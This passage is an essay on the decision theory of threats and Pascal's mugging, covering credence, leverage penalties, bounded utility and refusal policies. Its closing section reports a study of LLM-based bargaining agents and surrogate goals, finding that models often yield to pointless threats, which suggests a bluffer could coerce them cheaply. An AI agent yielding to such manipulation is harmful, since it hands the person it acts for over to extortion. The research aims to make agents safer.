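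*H* × (*p* - *r*) > *C*.

*H* and *C* are losses in the target's own utility, so how much the threatener hates being refused matters only if it changes *p* or *r*.

In the running example, where *C* is 10 and *H* is 50, this again gives a gap of 0.2. Suppose for now that the threatener would never punish a target that complied. The table shows how the break-even credence changes if the threatener announces a worse punishment but still demands 10.

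| Threatened harm | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 |
| 500,000 | 0.00002 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.000002 |

A target with a credence of one in 100,000 should refuse the first three demands and comply with the last, even though it is 99.999% sure that refusing would have no consequences. Extreme claims therefore seem to make credibility irrelevant. A lenient track record can lower a target's credence from 0.3 to 0.04, but it is hard to see what a target could learn about a stranger that would lower its credence to two in a million.

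This reasoning holds the credence fixed while the harm grows. If follow-through is ten times less likely for a threat that is ten times as large, the expected harm stays the same, and the threatener gains nothing by exaggerating. If follow-through is half as likely, the expected harm grows fivefold, and exaggerating works. A target that wants to resist extreme threats therefore needs a reason for its credence to fall at least as fast as the claimed harm grows, or must change another part of the calculation.

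### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an extreme version of the problem. A stranger claims that our world is a simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. A single caret means "to the power of", and each further caret repeats the previous operation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger.

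The name comes from Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists, so the infinite rewards on each side cancel out. The stranger's threat is finite, so a slightly higher probability on one side can determine which choice is better.

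A preference for simple explanations doesn't make the probability of a large threat small enough to offset its number of victims. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of assigning probabilities, each bit added to the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its initial probability. A threat against 10^99 people takes only one more digit to write than a threat against 10^9. A digit takes about 3.3 bits, so the larger threat starts out about a tenth as probable but has 10^90 times as many victims.

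One commenter objected that anyone who can imagine 3^^^^3 people can also imagine a probability of one in 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky answered that the target has to calculate the probability rather than pick one it likes, and that the standard method doesn't give one nearly that small. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars. But he worried about an AI that would always act on the calculation, and he had no solution that satisfied him.

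The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with an offer. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the money the next day. Pascal declines, and the mugger raises his offer until he is claiming magic powers. In the part quoted in the forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he would also use them to keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. At the second probability, a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is worth 100 happy days on average, while the 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. In the end, he hands over the wallet.

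The calculation is the same for the offer and the threat, but it is harder to explain why a mugger would carry out the threat. If the magic takes little effort, a mugger who keeps his promise is still better off than if he had never made it, because he has the wallet. A mugger who carries out his threat after the target refuses to pay does the work and gets nothing. Gauthier drew the same distinction between assurances and threats. The mugger who makes the offer also has a reputation to protect, because Pascal will notice whether his happy days arrive, whereas nobody in our world would see the simulated deaths.

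Bostrom's Pascal thinks a being with these powers has a one in ten chance of keeping its promise. He might reasonably put the chance that it would carry out a pointless massacre at one in 1,000. The threat would then be 100 times less credible than the offer, but the mugger could make up for this by threatening 100 times as many victims. Doubts about the threatener's motives protect the target from extreme threats only if those doubts grow with the size of the threat.

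### Larger punishments and larger lies

A bluffer can threaten a larger harm without using more resources, but a threatener that would carry out its threat needs more resources to inflict the larger harm. In the running example, inflicting 50 units of harm takes 4 units of the threatener's resources, so at the same rate 5,000,000 units would take 400,000. Suppose the target thinks that 30% of threateners would give up 4 units to punish a refusal. Its expected loss from refusing a larger threat depends on how quickly that percentage falls as the punishment takes more resources.

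| Threatened harm | Sacrifice needed | Expected loss if a tenth as many would sacrifice ten times as much | Expected loss if a hundredth as many would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 500 | 40 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 5,000,000 | 400,000 | 15 | 0.00015 |

In the third column, credence falls exactly as fast as the harm grows, so the target should comply with every threat or with none, depending on the starting credence. In the last column, credence falls faster than the harm grows, so the target should comply only with the smallest threat. Dufwenberg's games are weak evidence for this faster fall. In the games without messages, making punishment five times as expensive reduced it more than fivefold, though the offences also became milder.

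This argument would not apply to a threatener with magic powers, which could inflict a vast punishment as easily as a small one. Suppose the target's credence is one in a billion that it faces such a being and that the being would follow through. Then its credence in the threat never falls below one in a billion, however large the threatened harm, and any threatened harm above 10 billion makes complying the better choice.

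The mugger's demand is itself evidence against the powers he claims. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, point out that a being who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would probably not demand a wallet. Suppose one such being in a million would demand money in an alley, compared with one ordinary person in a thousand. Hearing the demand should then make Pascal think the powers a thousand times less likely than before. This reduction doesn't keep growing with the size of the promise, because a being that can already do almost anything wouldn't need the wallet any less if it were more powerful still. The mugger can therefore offset the reduction by promising a thousand times as much.

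One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why someone who really could destroy a vast population wouldn't exaggerate the number by a factor of ten or a hundred and ask for six dollars, or ten. The commenter argued that once a claim is far beyond anything the target could check, the target learns nothing from the exact figure. Another replied that it makes little difference if the true figure is smaller, as long as there is some chance that it is still enormous. Exaggeration helps the target only if bluffers make the largest claims so often that the share of threats that are sincere falls in proportion to the size of the threat.

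### A penalty for claiming to affect many people

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty that does grow with the number of lives threatened. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* traces this "leverage penalty" to a comment he left on Yudkowsky's post. If the lives of *N* people depended on one person's choice, only roughly one in *N* people could be in that person's position. The target should therefore divide its credence that it is in that position by *N*. Suppose this makes its credence in the whole threat 0.01/*N*, and the target counts each death as a loss of 50. Its expected loss from refusing is then 0.5 for any *N*, so it should keep its money.

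Under this penalty, credence falls exactly as fast as the number of victims grows, and the reason is independent of any wish to refuse. According to Wikipedia, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might also suppress hypotheses that are probable enough to deserve attention. For example, a scientist who found signs that her next decision could prevent a pandemic would have to overcome odds of billions to one before taking those signs seriously.

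The penalty also depends on the threat having many victims. A commenter on the original post suggested restating the threat as 3^^^^3 units of disutility by the target's own utility function, without saying how the mugger would cause it. If the mugger would make one person suffer for an unimaginably long time, the target's position is no longer so unusual. Hanson would then have to count moments of experience as well as people.

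A credence that falls only as fast as the harm can still fail if there may be many muggers. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal puts the probability of receiving a promised *x* days of bliss at

1/(10^6 × (*x* + 1,000)).

The probability that the mugger would keep a promise of *x* days, multiplied by *x*, is always less than a millionth of a day, so no single promise is worth the wallet. Before hearing the promise, Pascal guesses that the probability of it being *x* days is 1/2^*x*. The mugger then introduces his boss, who claims that if he was going to promise *x* days, she has arranged for 2^*x* other muggers to silently promise the same. The growing number of muggers cancels the falling probability of a large promise, so each possible value of *x* adds an amount that approaches a millionth of a day as *x* grows. There are infinitely many values, so the total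 is infinite. Pascal thinks the boss's story is almost certainly false, but even if he divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion to account for his doubt, it is still infinite.

Pascal can escape by choosing a probability that falls exponentially with *x*. The mugger asks why he should prefer that function to his first one, and Pascal admits his only reason is that he wants the offer to be a bad deal. A target that makes its probabilities fall faster only when a threat would otherwise succeed likewise has no reason except wanting the threat to fail.

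### When compliance might bring the punishment

A threatener the target knows nothing about might also punish it for complying. Somebody who would kill 3^^^^3 people over five dollars might kill them anyway, or might do so only if the target gives in. Several commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* thought these possibilities cancelled out. Others replied that people do what they say more often than they do the opposite. One answer was that generalisations about people may not apply to the mugger if he really comes from outside our world, and if he doesn't, he has begun with an outrageous lie for profit.

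On this reply, *p* doesn't have to fall as the claim grows, but the gap between *p* and *r* does. Suppose *p* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.000999, a gap of one in a million. The target should refuse a threat of 5,000,000, because complying would require a gap of two in a million. It should comply with a threat of 50,000,000, because that requires a gap of only 0.2 in a million. Yudkowsky thought that an AI calculating the probabilities honestly could not rely on them coming out exactly equal, and that with 3^^^^3 lives at stake any difference would determine its choice. Even if the difference favoured refusing, the target would still be basing its choice on a minute probability.

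Hiller and Hasan argue that the two sides balance. In their dialogue, a stranger tells Pascal that one of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he declined the offer. This possibility is no less likely just because nobody had mentioned it. For each remote reward Pascal might get by paying, he can find an equally large and probable one he might get by keeping his wallet, so he can ignore both. They call this the many-muggers reply, after the reply to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. Applied to threats, it would pair each being that tortures people if the target refuses with another that tortures them if the target complies.

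The argument does not imply that small probabilities should be ignored in general. The dialogue shows a problem with that policy, which some philosophers favor. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any moment, but the chance that he does so in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible. If Pascal ignored every chance that small, he would ignore the whole danger. The stranger answers that stepping back would reduce all these chances, so no opposing chance offsets them.

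Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), denies that remote possibilities cancel out exactly. In the paper, a descendant of Pascal is choosing between two shops. On the way to one, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. But that shop's soothing blue packaging might one day make a political leader less rash than the other shop's fierce orange would. Pascal's descendant wants to treat the two possibilities as balancing. The mugger replies that the stories aren't equally plausible just because both are absurd, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide the choice for someone who maximises expected utility.

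Hiller and Hasan allow that one set of possibilities may be more likely in some objective sense, but say that Pascal has no reason, given his evidence, to favour either. This is convincing about the shops but less so about a threat, because the threatener has told the target which choice will bring the punishment, and it would be surprising if that were no evidence. A man who says he will burn down your house unless you pay is clearly more likely to burn it down if you don't. The many-muggers reply therefore best suits threateners so strange that the target can't tell whether their statements make the punishment more or less likely.

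### A limit on how bad things can get

The target can also resist extreme threats if its utility function is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for it. Suppose the worst possible outcome is a loss of 5,000,000. For a demand of 10, the break-even credence then never falls below two in a million. A target whose credence is lower than that can refuse any claim, however large, even if its credence doesn't keep falling as the claim grows. The bound also limits what a threatener can extort. At a credence of one in 100,000, the target would give up at most 50.

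One argument for bounding the utility function is mathematical. Commenters on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* cite Peter de Blanc's result that, with probabilities like Solomonoff's, expected utility doesn't converge for most sensible unbounded utility functions. An agent with such a function couldn't compare two actions even if nobody had ever threatened it.

But a bound means that at some point additional harm hardly counts. Suppose the target treats the deaths of *n* people as a loss of 5,000,000 × *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000). The first thousand deaths are then a loss of about 5,000, while going from one billion deaths to two billion adds only about 2,500. One contributor to the discussion, who leaned towards accepting a bound, described a similar difficulty with long lives. Someone with a bounded utility function might accept a vastly shorter life in an almost certain case in return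 for one extra year in a very unlikely one.

A target can't adopt a bound just because it would be convenient. If the second billion deaths are as bad as the first by its own values, acting as though they weren't would mean ignoring something it cares about. The bound also has to be fairly low to help. With a limit of 10^30 deaths, the target would treat a threat against 3^^^^3 people as no worse than a threat against 10^30, but it would still have to comply at a credence of one in 10^28.

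### What a known payer attracts

None of these calculations includes the effect of the target's choice on later threateners, who may choose whom to threaten based on who has paid. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a conversation in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings. Such mistakes are easy to make when the right choice depends on whether a probability is one in a quadrillion or one in a quintillion. With a general policy, the target at least doesn't have to judge this while being threatened.

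A target that pays whenever the claimed harm is large enough may lose more than 10. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that if a mugger can get five dollars by naming a number, he can get ten dollars, a house or a lifetime of obedience by naming a larger one. If everything the target has is worth 100,000 to it, the first bluffer to work this out takes all 100,000. If a committed threatener arrives later, the target has nothing left to pay with and suffers the punishment it was trying to avoid.

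A target that gives everything to a bluffer can no longer pay a later mugger who really would kill 3^^^^3 people, so paying the bluffer also puts lives on that scale at risk. Another commenter's objection, that no loss of money could compare with any conceivable probability of 3^^^^3 deaths, leaves out this risk.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives a more ordinary version. A man with $20 meets two muggers who each want $10. One has a homemade single-shot pistol. The other is unarmed but claims that a friend, a professional sniper, is probably watching from a few hundred yards away. If the man pays both, he can't afford the bus and has to walk home through a dangerous part of town, where a third mugger may be waiting. Paying for the threat he can't check leaves him less money to protect himself from the dangers he knows about.

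### What refusal costs

A committed threatener may still threaten a target known to refuse. Let *m* be the probability that this ever happens, and suppose the punishment is 5,000,000. A policy of refusal then loses 5,000,000*m* on average, while a policy of paying any demand backed by a large enough claimed punishment loses about 100,000 to the first clever bluffer. Refusal is better when *m* is below 0.02, which is 10,000 times the break-even credence for a single demand of 10. Even when *m* is higher, paying helps only if the committed threatener arrives before bluffers have taken everything.

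A more careful target might pay small demands and refuse large ones. If it never pays more than 10, the harm from one committed threatener that would punish it for refusing outweighs the payments to 500,000 bluffers. Paying could still be a mistake, depending on how many bluffers it would attract, and if a threat takes only a message, one person could send a million. But this reasoning justifies refusing ever larger threats only if the number of bluffers for each committed threatener grows as fast as the claimed harm. Treating refusal as a policy therefore doesn't remove the problem of extreme claims, but it lets the target ask how many bluffers there would be for each committed threatener, which is a better question than how likely this particular stranger is to have magic powers.

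Refusing is more likely to be the right choice when nobody can see whether the punishment is carried out. A bluffer can then threaten everyone, gain from those who comply and lose nothing when others refuse, because a refusal can't expose the bluff.

This also rules out a compromise in which the target complies at random, often enough to avoid some punishments but too rarely to make threats worthwhile. In the running example, a threatener that always follows through loses on average if the target complies less than about 29% of the time, but an undetectable bluffer gains from any chance of compliance, even 1%.

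Refusing is also less dangerous when later targets can't see what happened, because then only threateners committed to punishing refusal would carry out the threat. Many of these would prefer not to threaten a target they knew would refuse, since punishing it would leave them worse off than making no demand. The exceptions are threateners that misjudge the target or enjoy punishing enough to hope it refuses.

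On the other hand, a target that refuses threats of unseen punishment can't learn from its mistakes. If it can see that threateners keep punishing it for refusing, it learns that its policy is bad and can change it. But if it refuses a hundred threats against people in simulations, it sees no punishment whether the threateners were all bluffing or all sincere. Even if the target suffers little from this itself, the people in the simulations might suffer a great deal.

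Refusal is most justified when anyone could make the threat. Yudkowsky wondered whether he resisted the mugger out of an instinct against being exploited by such arguments. The commenter who worried about losing everything would probably give in to a mugger who appeared out of thin air, because few others could copy him. This exception is reasonable as a response to evidence of the mugger's power, but appearing by magic doesn't show that he would carry out the threat if refused.

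The same commenter would help pay to deflect a meteor, since a meteor doesn't choose its victims by whether they pay. In a similar case from Balfour's dialogue, a mugger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will fund a vaccine and save humanity from a plague. The descendant puts the probability at one in a quadrillion, but with ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives on average. In Schelling's terms this is a warning. If it is true, nobody is deciding whether to punish the descendant, so a reputation for refusing won't make the plague less likely. It would only discourage people from inventing such warnings to get free drinks.

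### How language models respond to threats

An agent that refuses threats can also try to make follow-through less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents built on large language models that make decisions for a person. The person gives the agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care about preventing something harmless as much as it cares about preventing real damage. For example, it might care about stopping a threatener from burning their own money. Someone who would have threatened to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the person's business can then threaten to burn $100 instead. This threat is as likely to work as the original, but if the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the person loses nothing.

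The experiments used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend money baking pineapple pizzas. In preliminary tests without surrogate goals, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that truly pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. For example, if someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake extremely salty bread, the other person probably has some reason to mind.

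For the main experiments, the researchers told the models to ignore threats that were harmless or not credible, and to give in to severe ones that were likely enough to be carried out. The models' later behaviour therefore reflects these instructions as well as their own judgement. A simple prompt describing the surrogate goal worked poorly at making them treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a procedure that translated the threat into its ordinary equivalent and then asked the model to respond to that.

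Carrying out either threat in a pair would cost the threatener the same amount of money, so these comparisons can't show whether a model becomes more sceptical when follow-through is more expensive. Some scenarios gave the model a reason to believe the threat, for instance that the threatener was known to be vindictive, but the main results average over all the scenarios. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The preliminary tests suggest that a language model may respond to the form of a threat without considering whether the punishment would do any harm, in which case a bluffer wouldn't need to claim that the punishment was terrible.
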